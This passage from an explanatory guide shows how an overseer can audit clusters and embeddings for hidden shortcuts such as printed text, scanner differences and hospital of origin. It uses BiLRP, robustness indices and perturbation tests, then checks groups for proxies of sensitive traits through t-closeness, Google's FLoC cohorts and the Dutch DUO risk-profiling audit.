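For clusters built from a table of measurements, an overseer can check this with simple arithmetic. The squared distance from a patient to a centroid is a sum with one term per variable, so the reason that a patient is in group 2 and not in group 3 also splits by variable. Let x be the patient, a the centroid of group 2 and b the centroid of group 3. Variable i then contributes

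(x_i − b_i)² − (x_i − a_i)²

A positive number pulls the patient towards group 2 and a negative one towards group 3. Here is one patient, with lab results scaled from 0 to 1 and a third variable that is 1 if nobody ordered a lactate test:

| Variable | Patient | Group 2 centroid | Group 3 centroid | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.01 |
| Bilirubin | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.01 |
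| Lactate test missing | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.80 |

This patient's lab results are exactly average for group 3, and the patient is in group 2 only because the lactate test is missing. If the missing test is also the main reason most other members are in group 2, the group mainly reflects who did not get the test.

### How BiLRP explains a similarity

The same sum is of little use for an embedding, because its numbers have no names. The overseer needs to know which parts of the original images made two embeddings alike. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, developed a method for this called BiLRP. It starts from the dot product, a common measure of how similar two embeddings are:

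similarity = φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + … + φ_h(x)φ_h(x′)

Here x and x′ are the two images and φ_m(x) is number m in the embedding of x. BiLRP divides this similarity among pairs of image parts:

1. The network computes both embeddings.
2. For one number in the first embedding, the software works backwards through the network by a procedure called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Each neuron passes its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has 4 to pass on and two neurons contributed 6 and 2 to it, they receive 3 and 1. At the bottom is a relevance map, which divides that one embedding number among the parts of the image.
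3. The software repeats this for every number in both embeddings.
4. For each pair of parts, one from each image, it multiplies their relevance to the same embedding number and adds up the products over all the numbers.

In symbols, if R_im is the relevance of part i of the first image to number m, and R′_jm is the relevance of part j of the second image to the same number, the pair contributes

R_ij = R_i1 R′_j1 + R_i2 R′_j2 + … + R_ih R′_jh

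Suppose that two X-rays each have two parts, a printed label and the lungs, and that the embedding has two numbers. The relevance maps are:

| Part | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray A, label | 3 | 0 |
| X-ray A, lungs | 1 | 1 |
| X-ray B, label | 3 | 0 |
| X-ray B, lungs | 0 | 2 |

The embeddings are (4, 1) and (3, 2), so the similarity is 4 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 14. The two labels contribute 3 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 9, nearly two thirds of the total. The two pairs of lungs contribute only 2, and A's lungs with B's label contribute the remaining 3.

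Eberle and colleagues prove that the contributions add up exactly to the similarity when the network is of a common type and has no constant terms. In other networks, the sum may only approximate the similarity. The method also needs a separate map for each number in an image's embedding, so they compressed their image network's embeddings to 100 numbers to save time.

A network trained to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences provided a test of BiLRP with a known answer. A correct explanation should connect the digits that match, and BiLRP came closer to this than three simpler methods. BiLRP was then applied to video frames that an image network had scored as similar. In a clip of a footballer taking a corner kick, part of the similarity came from the corner flag, which does not move.

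### Chest X-rays that matched because of text

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues used BiLRP to look for such cues in widely used models. Their main case recreates the early pandemic, when few X-rays of COVID-19 patients existed. They combined 2,597 pre-pandemic X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from a public GitHub collection. The GitHub images came from many sources, and 342 of them showed COVID-19.

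Kauffmann and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect COVID-19 using embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a model trained to match medical images with their captions. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative images, was 88.6%. On the GitHub images alone it was 75.2%, and the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the negative images as COVID-19.

The overall figure looks better because the test set also included 45 negative images from the NIH, all of which the classifier got right. The 40% is based on just 25 negative images from GitHub, 10 of which it flagged, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Even 20% would be a serious problem in a hospital.

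BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP rated pairs of COVID-positive X-rays as similar largely because both images had text on them. Relevance maps for the classifier suggest how this led to false positives. The classifier treated markings in the upper right corner, where the NIH images had them, as evidence against COVID-19. Negative images from GitHub had different markings, so the classifier often classified them as positive.

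An overseer who knew where each image came from could have found the problem by comparing error rates across sources. BiLRP did not need that information, so it is more useful when the source is unrecorded or nobody suspects it.

### Adding a logo to every truck

Kauffmann and colleagues also tested three general image models and an ordinary network trained on labelled images. CLIP, on which PubMedCLIP is based, learned by matching images with captions from the internet. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned from images alone, by giving similar embeddings to different crops of the same picture.

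The first task was to tell eight kinds of truck apart. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two photographs of garbage trucks partly by a text logo in the corner. The researchers therefore pasted a similar logo onto all 400 test images, so that it no longer helped to identify the truck. The second task was to tell 16 kinds of fish apart, and the models often responded to the people holding the fish. The researchers measured accuracy again on only the images with people in them, weighting them to balance the kinds of fish.

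| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish | Fish, images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

CLIP fell from first place to second on the trucks. In 55% of its errors on the altered images, it mistook another kind of truck for a garbage truck, compared with less than 15% for the other models. Relying on the logo would produce this mistake, so the pattern is stronger evidence that CLIP relied on it than the 4.5-point drop is.

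The fish results are harder to interpret. The network trained on labels also lost accuracy on images with people, and its accuracy fell further on images without them (81.9%). SimCLR did about equally badly on both. A cue that helps on a mixed set of images can't help when all of them have it or none do, but the subsets may also be harder.

For the trucks, the researchers tried a repair inside CLIP. Each filter in an early layer of the network produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records where in the image its pattern appears. They removed the feature maps that responded most strongly to text and then measured accuracy again:

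| Feature maps removed | Original trucks | Trucks, logo added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing five maps almost eliminated the effect of the logo without reducing ordinary accuracy. Removing twenty also stopped the logo from affecting CLIP, but CLIP lost other information it needed.

### Whether the learning method or the data is to blame

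Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these effects arise more from the way unsupervised models learn than from flawed data. Text and faces help CLIP match images to captions, so its training strengthens those features. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to recognize a picture from crops, which usually include a person in the middle but often cut off a logo in the corner. This fits the BiLRP results, in which the three models used different cues in the same photographs.

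The comparison does not fully separate the two causes, because CLIP also learned from different data. A cleaner test would train all three models on the same images. Another experiment in the study comes closer to this. The researchers built a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which flags a product if its photograph is far from every photograph of a good product. They tried three ways of adding up pixel differences, all on the same photographs, and then switched to image-resizing software that produces smoother pictures. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if the detector catches most defects and raises few false alarms.

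| How the detector adds up pixel differences | Original resizing | Smoother resizing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain differences | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 |

With squared differences, the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, even though the images had improved. It had relied partly on fine grain that the old software left in the images. Plain differences count small amounts of grain across the whole image, while higher powers give more weight to the few pixels that differ most, which are usually at the defect. The data were the same for all three distances, so the choice of distance matters.

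But the data matter as well. The grain existed only because of the first resizing software, and in the X-ray experiment every NIH image was negative, so anything that revealed an image's source also helped to predict the diagnosis. The learning method largely determines which cues are prominent in an embedding, but whether they correlate with the right answer depends on the data. The argument is useful to an overseer because it shows that collecting more images of the same kind may not help.

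### From similar pairs to clusters

Apart from the defect detector, these experiments examined similarity and not clusters. The two are closely linked, however. If software scales every embedding to length 1, as is common, then

squared distance = 2 − 2 × similarity

Text that makes two X-rays more similar also brings them closer together, so k-means is more likely to group them. Whether it does depends on how much the images differ in other ways. In a two-dimensional map of the PubMedCLIP embeddings, the visible clusters matched the source of the images more closely than the diagnosis, but such maps can exaggerate the gaps between clusters.

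Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, ran the direct test on tissue images. Laboratories slice, stain and scan tissue, and their stains and scanners differ. A pathology foundation model is a large network that learns from many such images, usually without labels, and produces embeddings for other programs to use. The researchers took embeddings from one such model, Phikon-v2, for lymph-node images from five Dutch medical centres. Some images showed breast cancer that had spread, and others showed normal tissue.

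The embeddings were clustered with k-means, and the number of clusters was chosen by silhouette score. The adjusted Rand index was 0.46 between the clusters and the medical centres, and 0.00 between the clusters and the presence of cancer. Three of the centres used the same scanner, and their images formed a single cloud, so the clusters seem to reflect the equipment more than the centre itself.

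After the researchers trained the model further to ignore such differences, the ARI was 0.01 for the centres and 0.67 for cancer. The embeddings had contained the information about cancer before this training, but it was too weak to shape the clusters. Phikon-v2 is an extreme case, with the lowest robustness score of the ten models they tested.

### The Robustness Index

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a way to measure the problem without clustering anything. For each image, one finds the k images with the nearest embeddings. Over all images, the Robustness Index is

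R = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same medical centre

Suppose an image shows breast cancer and comes from centre A. Its five nearest neighbours (k = 5) are two breast images from A, two colon images from A and one breast image from centre B. Three share its cancer type and four share its centre, so the index is 3/4, or 0.75. A value below 1 means that the centre influences which images lie close together more than the cancer type does.

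De Jong and colleagues evaluated ten foundation models on 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types and five centres, with k set to 50. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow scored 0.93, Phikon scored 0.84, and its newer version, Phikon-v2, scored 0.74. A simple classifier identified the centre from Phikon-v2's embeddings 99.3% of the time, but the cancer type only 83.0% of the time.

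A probe can read information that the model may not use, so de Jong and colleagues also tested a classifier that gives each image the most common cancer type among its neighbours. When it was wrong, they checked whether the misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the image. With five centres, 20% would be expected to by chance. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

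An overseer should compare the index with its chance level, which varies with the dataset. With two equally common cancer types and ten equally large centres, random neighbours would share the cancer type half the time and the centre a tenth of the time, so an embedding with no information about either would score 5. De Jong and colleagues had five cancer types and five centres, which keeps the chance level near 1. With other data, the overseer should estimate it by shuffling the embeddings among the images and recomputing the index.

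### Newer measures, and what they leave out

Later work uses a different formula under the same name. PathoROB, a benchmark that covers 34 medical centres, counts only the neighbours that set the disease against the centre:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same disease from another centre, and OS is the number with another disease from the same centre. In the example, SO is 1 and OS is 2, so the new index is 0.33, whereas the old one was 0.75. The new index runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 disease and centre have equal influence. Scores from the two formulas are not comparable. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the 20 models in the PathoROB study scored between 0.463 and 0.877.

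Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out that the new index silently ignores any image with no SO or OS neighbours. On the lymph-node images, only 10% to 46% of the images counted, depending on the model, so the scores of different models described different sets of images. Their alternative searches as far as necessary and gives every image its own margin:

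margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

Here d_SO is the average distance to the five nearest images with the same disease from other centres, and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest with another disease from the same centre. If these are 0.3 and 0.2, the margin is −0.2, and the image is closer to those from its own centre than to those with its own disease.

Virchow2's median margin on the lymph-node images was 0.20, one of the two highest, but 12.9% of the images still had a margin of zero or below, compared with 93.2% for Phikon-v2. On all three benchmarks, the worst tenth of images had a negative average margin in every model. An overseer who approves a model because its average margin is good may therefore still accept groups that sort a minority of patients by hospital.

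These margins also predict how much accuracy a classifier loses when centre and diagnosis coincide more often in its training data. Grisi and colleagues found that models with higher margins lost less accuracy, with a rank correlation between 0.88 and 0.93 on new images from the same centres.

The margin requires a diagnosis for every image, which a hospital may not have when it is looking for unknown types of patient. In *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025) use a measure that requires only the name of the hospital each image came from. They treat each hospital's images as a cluster and compute the silhouette, which ranged from 0.028 for the model KEEP to 0.686 for PLIP on 621 skin slides from two Spanish hospitals. However, they compute it on a two-dimensional map, which can be misleading,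 as the khipu clusters showed. Computing it on the original embeddings as well would be safer.

A group can also be linked to a hospital without being an artefact. If one hospital treats most of a region's liver patients, a real liver group will contain many of that hospital's patients. The overseer can check whether liver patients from other hospitals join the group too, and whether this hospital's other patients stay out of it. De Jong and colleagues warn that because patients differ between centres, it may be impossible to remove all trace of the centre without losing medical information.

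### Clustering the explanations

All these measures need someone to name the suspect, such as the hospital or the scanner. BiLRP does not, but it explains one pair of images at a time, and 10,000 X-rays make about 50 million pairs. An older technique reduces the work by clustering the explanations themselves. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in 2019 as spectral relevance analysis:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image that a classifier assigns to a given class.
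2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to the maps most like it.
4. Use spectral clustering to find sets of maps with many links inside them and few between them.
5. Look at some images from each set.

Spectral clustering puts the links into a matrix L = D − W, where W holds the strength of the link between each pair of maps and D holds the total strength of each map's links on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of L show how close the maps are to forming separate sets. If the maps form three sets with no links between them, three eigenvalues are zero. If a few weak links connect the sets, one eigenvalue is zero, two are close to zero, and the next is much larger. The number of eigenvalues before this jump suggests how many sets to look for.

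In the best-known result, one set of maps for the class "horse" centred on a corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's tag there, and the classifier was using it. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse.

To apply this to group 2, the overseer trains a classifier to reproduce the group's membership, then clusters the classifier's relevance maps. If the maps for 30% of members centre on the same corner, that corner needs a closer look. The method works best for a cue that stays in one place and affects only some of the members. A cue that every member shares would not form a separate cluster, so the overseer should also look at the average map. The clusters of maps are themselves self-generated categories and may be accidents of the method.

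### Altering the suspected cue and measuring again

Relevance maps can mislead. They depend on the rule for passing relevance down the network. In the digit test by Eberle and colleagues, one setting of that rule produced negative contributions that should not have been there, and another setting removed most of them. A map also shows where a cue is but not what it is. If it highlights a bright corner containing text, the cue could be the text or the brightness. A cue that covers the whole image, such as the colour of a stain, may not stand out on a map. Finally, a person who browses many maps may remember mainly the striking ones.

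So a map is best treated as a lead, which the overseer tests by changing only the suspected cue and measuring again. Suppose that 200 X-rays in group 2 have a printed label. The overseer covers the labels with a shade that matches the background and reassigns the images to the stored centroids, and 120 of them leave the group. When the overseer instead covers an equally large area elsewhere on each image, only 10 leave. The label itself therefore accounts for the membership of roughly 110 of the 200. Pasting the label onto images outside the group should move some of them into it.

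Rerunning the clustering from scratch on the covered images is also worthwhile. The first test shows which patients the label puts in group 2, while this one shows whether group 2 would form without the labels. If a similar group still forms, the label may only have blurred its boundary.

Kauffmann and colleagues ran this kind of test on the trucks by adding the logo. For the X-rays, they report relevance maps and error rates by source, but no test with the text covered. It is very plausible that text drove the similarity between the X-rays, but this conclusion has less support than the result for the trucks.

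A laboratory can test for the effects of scanners and stains, which cannot be covered up in an image, by processing the same tissue in several ways. In the public PLISM collection, the same tissue samples appear with 13 stains, each scanned on seven scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses the collection to test seven pathology models. For each patch of tissue, software searches 256 patches from another scanner or stain for the one with the most similar embedding. Only one of the 256 shows the same spot. The models picked the wrong spot 2% to 25% of the time when the scanner changed, and 17% to 44% of the time when the stain changed. The stain figures somewhat overstate the problem, because each stain needs its own slice of tissue and neighbouring slices do not contain exactly the same cells.

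The same work then trains the models to match patches of the same spot across scanners and stains. The errors fell to below 1% for scanners held out of training and to between 7% and 12% for held-out stains. The work also publishes its code. It reports that, as of September 2026, Filiot and colleagues had not disclosed the method behind their own improvement, so outsiders could not check it.

By contrast, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven existing models on soft-tissue tumours and found several of them encouragingly robust, particularly when the training included a few slides with varied stains. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* found that robustness varies between models and is only partly related to overall accuracy. A hospital therefore cannot infer a model's robustness from its general reputation, and should test the model on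 the hospital's own slides.

A negative result also needs careful interpretation, because several cues can carry the same information. If the printed label and the scanner's grain both identify the hospital, covering the label may not move any patients out of the group, since the grain is enough to keep them together. The overseer would have to alter both at once to see the effect. If the group still matches the hospital after that, either the patients really differ or there is another cue that nobody has found.

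## Checking whether a category stands in for a sensitive trait

A cluster can track patients' ethnicity or income, just as it can track which scanner was used, through cues that carry the same information. This can happen even when ethnicity is left out of the data. A proxy is a variable or category that carries information about a trait it does not name, and a clustering method can create one without anyone intending it.

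### How a group comes to follow a trait that nobody supplied

Suppose 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients belong to an ethnic minority. The software clusters patients on three yes-or-no facts: whether they live in the eastern districts, whether they missed an appointment last year, and whether they lack a letter from a family doctor. Each fact is true of 60% of the minority patients and 30% of the others, and within each group, the facts are unrelated to one another.

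| Facts that are true | Minority patients | Other patients | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 274 | 4% |
| One | 58 | 353 | 14% |
| Two | 86 | 151 | 36% |
| All three | 43 | 22 | 67% |

Each fact alone is a weak clue, since only a third of the patients it applies to belong to the minority. But each one doubles the odds that a patient belongs to the minority, so all three together raise the odds from 1:4 to 2:1. Clustering groups patients who are alike on several variables at once, so it can combine weak clues into a strong one. A cluster of the patients for whom all three facts are true would be two thirds minority, even though the data have no ethnicity column.

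Whether this harms anyone depends on how the hospital uses the group. It might give patients in the group an extra phone call, or move them down the queue for a bed.

### The t-closeness test

The simplest check compares a group's make-up with that of the whole population. The overseer chooses a limit t and flags group C for trait X if

share of X in C − share of X in the population > t

In the example, the minority makes up 20% of the population. With t set to 0.1, the overseer flags any group whose minority share is above 30%. It therefore flags the patients with two facts (36%) and those with all three (67%).

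The test simplifies an idea from *t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007), a paper about publishing medical records. Publishers already knew to make each record identical to several others in details such as age and postcode. This hides which record is whose, but if all three records that match Bob's age and postcode show heart disease, an observer still learns that Bob has it. Li and colleagues treat the make-up of the whole population as public knowledge and limit how much more an observer can learn from someone's group.

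Their version measures the distance between two whole distributions, so it can catch a cluster that the simple check misses. Suppose four ethnic groups make up 60%, 13%, 7% and 20% of the population, and 68%, 0%, 10% and 22% of a cluster. No group's share is more than 8 points higher in the cluster than in the population, so the simple check passes the cluster at t = 0.1, even though the second group is missing from it. Their version takes half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 13 points and exceeds the limit.

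For ordered traits such as income, Li and colleagues also account for how far apart the values are. Suppose nine salaries from 3,000 to 11,000 are equally common overall. People in one group earn 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000, and people in another earn 6,000, 8,000 and 11,000. Half the sum of the absolute differences between a group's salary distribution and the overall one is 0.67 for both groups, but only membership in the first reveals that someone is poorly paid. The Earth Mover's Distance measures how far people would have to move along the salary scale to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.375 for the first group and 0.167 for the second.

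A fixed t can also miss large relative differences when a trait is rare. If 1% of patients have HIV, a group in which 10% have it passes at t = 0.1, although its members are ten times as likely to have the virus as patients overall. An overseer should use a lower t for rare traits or also check the ratio of the two shares.

### How Google sorted browsers into cohorts

Google applied a version of this test to millions of people in 2021. Advertisers had long tracked people across the web with third-party cookies, small files that let one company recognize the same browser on many sites. Google planned to remove these cookies from its Chrome browser and proposed Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC) as a replacement. Advertisers would see the ID number of a person's cohort, a group of thousands of people with similar recent browsing, instead of tracking each person individually.

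The Chromium Projects' *FLoC Origin Trial & Clustering*, Google's own technical account, describes it as unsupervised clustering. It worked as follows:

1. The browser listed the sites that its user had visited in the past seven days, by domain name only. It counted only sites that loaded ads or used FLoC, and it needed at least seven.
2. It converted each domain name into a list of random-looking numbers. The name determined the numbers, so every browser produced the same list for the same site.
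3. It added up the lists position by position and kept only the signs, which gave a string of 1s and 0s called a hash.
4. A Google server counted how many users had each hash, using people who synced their browsing data with Google. It divided the hashes in two by their first digit, then divided each half by the next digit, and so on. It stopped wherever a further split would leave fewer than 2,000 of these users on either side.
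5. Google numbered the resulting cohorts and sent the list to every browser. Each browser looked up its own cohort and gave the number to sites that asked.

Suppose each list has only two numbers: (0.9, −0.4) for a news site, (−0.3, −0.8) for a recipe site and (−1.1, 0.5) for a football site. Someone who visits the first two sites has a sum of (0.6, −1.2), so the hash is 10. If the same person also visits the football site, the sum becomes (−0.5, −0.7) and the hash changes to 00.

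People with similar histories are more likely to have the same hash. For two people who visit a and b sites and have s of them in common, the chance that any one digit agrees is

1 − θ / 180°, where cos θ = s / √(a × b)

If two people each visit ten sites and have eight in common, cos θ is 0.8, θ is about 37° and each digit agrees about 80% of the time. The cohorts in the trial depended on 13 to 20 digits. With 15 digits, the two would be in the same cohort only about 3% of the time, which is still roughly a thousand times as often as two people with no sites in common.

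The trial produced 33,872 cohorts. Even the least varied of them contained 735 different browsing histories.

### What Google's filter checked

Before releasing the cohort numbers, Google looked for cohorts whose members visited sensitive sites unusually often. It used categories from its own advertising rules, such as medical, adult, political and religious sites. If a cohort's rate of visits to one of these categories was more than 10 percentage points above the general rate (t = 0.1), Google blocked the cohort, and its members' browsers did not give sites a cohort number. Google blocked 792 cohorts this way, or about 2.3%.

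The filter did not check who a cohort's members were. A cohort made up entirely of people of one race could have passed, even though Google's advertising rules named race as a trait that advertisers should not use for targeting.

The choice of categories drew criticism before the trial began. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops standards for the web, and its Technical Architecture Group (TAG) reviews new proposals. In the group's *Early design review for the FLoC API* (2021), one reviewer objected that it was unclear who decided what counted as sensitive. Another pointed out that if an algorithm generates the categories, nobody can promise that none will be sensitive. The reviewers asked Google to:

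- involve a diverse set of people in defining "sensitive"
- consider whether the definition should differ between regions
- keep a lasting public record of it that no single company controls
- explain how the record would stay up to date

They also suggested erring on the side of privacy where nobody knew whether a category was sensitive.

These requests would also suit a hospital. A list of traits is more trustworthy if it is written before anyone sees the groups, because its writers don't yet know which traits they would have to leave out to avoid trouble.

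Mozilla's *Privacy analysis of FLoC* raised the problem that a cohort can pass as a whole while part of it fails, which a better list would not solve. Suppose 5% of all users visit a sensitive type of site. A cohort has 1,800 English speakers, 4% of whom visit such sites, and 200 French speakers, 40% of whom do. The rate for the whole cohort is 7.6%, well within the limit. But a website can usually see a browser's language, so it could infer that a French speaker in this cohort has a 40% chance of visiting those sites. The overseer should therefore repeat the test within any subgroup that recipients of the group number can recognize.

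In August 2021 Google told the W3C reviewers that feedback from them and others had persuaded it to rework FLoC's design. At the start of 2022 it replaced FLoC with Topics, in which browsers reported interests from a list that people had written. In the group's *Early design review for the Topics API* (2022), Google contrasted this list with FLoC's cohorts, which "had no obvious meaning", but accepted that harmless topics might still correlate with sensitive ones. PPC Land's *Chrome kills most Privacy Sandbox technologies after adoption fails* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Google announced it would retire Topics too, giving low adoption as a reason.

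### Whether the cohorts followed race

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2021), a digital-rights group, predicted that FLoC would very likely group people partly by traits such as ethnicity, age and income, because online behaviour is linked to them. Google published no figures on this. In *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web*, Berke and Calacci (2022) rebuilt the method and tested the prediction on other data.

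They used a year of browsing records from over 90,000 devices in 50,000 US households that had agreed to the tracking in return for rewards and had reported their race and income. For each of the 52 weeks, they drew ten panels that matched the US population on both traits. They then ran FLoC's clustering separately on each of the 520 panels, which had an average of 21,875 devices.

These panels were too small for cohorts of 2,000, so Berke and Calacci set the minimum size to 30, which kept the ratio between the number of cohorts and their minimum size close to that in Google's trial. An earlier version of the study used a minimum of 32.

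Small cohorts cause a problem for the t-closeness test, because chance alone can push a group over the limit. Black households made up 13% of each panel, so at t = 0.1 the test flags a cohort if their share is above 23%. In a cohort of 32, that means eight or more members. If software fills a cohort at random, the probability of this is

P(8 or more) = Σ C(32, i) × 0.13^i × 0.87^(32−i), for i from 8 to 32

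or about 4.8%. Here C(32, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of 32. The result depends heavily on the size of the group:

| Group size | Members needed to break the limit | Probability for a random group |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7 | 8.6% |
| 32 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 24 | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | 461 | Practically zero |

The share in a random cohort varies around 13% with a standard deviation of √(0.13 × 0.87 / n), which is about 6 percentage points for a cohort of 32 and 0.75 points for a cohort of 2,000. A 10-point excess is unremarkable in the small cohort but more than 13 standard deviations in the large one. The test would flag about 24 out of 500 random cohorts of 32. When Berke and Calacci simulated 33,872 random cohorts at the scale of Google's trial, none exceeded the limit.

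Large groups have the reverse problem. If 16% of a group of 2,000 have the trait, compared with 13% of the population, chance would produce such an excess less than once in 10,000 tries. The group still passes the test because the excess is only 3 points. An overseer should report both the size of the excess and how often chance would produce it, since a small but real difference can matter when it affects many people.

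Berke and Calacci allowed for chance by comparing the number of flagged cohorts with the number expected from random assignment. They calculated the expected number with the formula above and checked it by shuffling the devices' hashes.

For each racial group and each income group, the pattern of visits to the most popular sites differed from the overall pattern, with p-values below 0.0001. A random quarter of the devices showed no such difference. Yet the cohorts broke the limit for race or income no more often than random cohorts would, and changing the minimum size to 25, 35 or 2,000 did not alter this.

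Berke and Calacci offer three explanations:

- The differences in browsing may be too small to affect the cohorts.
- FLoC may group people by interests that have little to do with race or income.
- FLoC may simply be bad at grouping people with similar browsing.

Some evidence supports the first. The tests in the earlier version used about 2.9 million weekly records, and with so much data even tiny differences have very small p-values. The most popular site received 2.4% of visits from Black households' devices and 2.2% of visits from White households' devices. Some gaps were larger. For one less popular site, the shares were 0.36% and 0.14%, respectively.

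The hashing arithmetic also makes the third explanation plausible. If two people who share eight of their ten sites rarely land in the same cohort, a cohort probably contains many people with little in common. In that case the result is not very reassuring, because a method that grouped people more accurately might also separate them by race. Berke and Calacci make the same point about future versions of FLoC.

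The study is also limited because its volunteers may browse more alike than the general public and its cohorts were much smaller than Google's. Counting the cohorts that exceed a threshold can also miss a weak link with race spread across all cohorts. It would help to compare how much each race's share varies between cohorts with how much it would vary by chance.

### Groups that pass each week can still identify people

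FLoC was also supposed to prevent websites from recognizing individuals. A single cohort number hid each person among thousands, but browsers could calculate a new number every week. Two sites that stored these numbers over several weeks could recognize the same device by its sequence.

To measure this risk, Berke and Calacci divided the browsing records into 305,312 four-week samples and formed cohorts of at least 2,000 for each week. More than half of the samples had a unique sequence of cohorts after three weeks, and more than 95% did after four.

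Sequences become unique this quickly because the number of possible sequences grows about a hundredfold each week. With about 100 cohorts each week, there are about 100 possible sequences after one week, 10,000 after two, a million after three and 100 million after four. If cohorts were assigned at random, the share of unique sequences among N samples would be about e^(−N/M), where M is the number of possible sequences. That share is practically zero after two weeks, 74% after three and over 99% after four. The measured figures are a little lower, probably because many people's habits, and therefore their cohorts, persist from week to week.

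Adding users makes this worse. The minimum cohort size stays the same, so more users mean more cohorts and many more possible sequences. With 33,872 cohorts, over a billion sequences are possible after two weeks, about ten times the estimated 100 million devices in Google's trial.

A hospital could make the same mistake if it recalculated patients' groups every day and shared the group numbers with outside researchers. A week of these numbers might identify individual patients even if each day's groups passed every test. An overseer should therefore test the whole sequence that a recipient can collect.

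### Searching for unfair treatment without trait data

A t-closeness test requires knowing the sensitive trait of every member, or at least of a good sample. Organizations often don't have this information, and European data-protection law restricts its collection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to FLoC on similar grounds, arguing that Google would have needed to run huge audits using such data to check whether its cohorts stood in for race, religion or health.

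From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO checked whether students who received a grant for living away from home actually lived away from home. A rule scored each student by type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. The rule contained no information about ethnicity, but it led to unequal treatment of students who were born outside Europe or had a parent who was. In 2024 the government apologized and announced €61 million in compensation.

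Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) used clustering to audit DUO's simple scoring rule in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. The rule itself did not form clusters or learn from data.

The score was roughly a number for age and distance, multiplied by a factor for education. A 21-year-old living 2 to 5 km from their parents started with 65. The factor was 1.2 for a student at the lowest levels of vocational education, giving a score of 78, and 0.8 for a university student, giving 52. Only the vocational student counted as high risk, which required a score of 60 or more.

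To find groups that the rule treated differently, Holstege and colleagues adapted a method called hierarchical bias-aware clustering. The auditor first chooses a measure of treatment, which in this case was 1 for a student rated high risk and 0 for anyone else. The method then splits the students step by step:

1. It starts with all the students in one cluster.
2. It picks the cluster in which the measure varies most, leaving out any that it has already tried to split. For a yes-or-no measure, this is the cluster whose high-risk rate is closest to 50%.
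3. It splits that cluster in two with k-modes, a relative of k-means for data in categories. The centre of a k-modes cluster is the most common value of each variable, and the distance to it is the number of variables that differ.
4. It keeps the split if both parts are large enough and at least one has a high-risk rate no lower than that of the original cluster.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it can make no more splits.

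The condition on rates in step 4 never blocks a split, because the original cluster's rate is an average of the rates in its two parts. The minimum cluster size therefore determines when the splitting ends. Holstege and colleagues considered minimums from 5,000 to 30,000 students, so a badly treated group of 2,000 could not have had its own cluster. The algorithm uses the high-risk ratings only to choose which cluster to split, and it then divides that cluster by the students' characteristics.

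Holstege and colleagues formed the clusters from 80% of the students and kept the other 20% for testing the differences, assigning each of those students to the nearest cluster centre. This avoided using the same data twice. They also used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% limit for p-values by the number of clusters tested. In simulations with no real differences, the clusters appeared to differ when tested on the data that had formed them, but not on new data.

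The analysis of 2014 covered 214,599 students and produced three clusters:

| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University students, often living far from their parents |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Mostly students in higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | More vocational students, living closer to their parents |

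The differences in the high-risk rate were highly significant on the held-out students, which is unsurprising because the auditors clustered students by education, age and distance, and DUO's rule calculated the risk from the same three characteristics. Clusters that differ in these will almost inevitably differ in their risk ratings, even for new students. The test confirms that the rule rates the clusters differently, but the figures on migration background are needed to show that the difference may matter legally.

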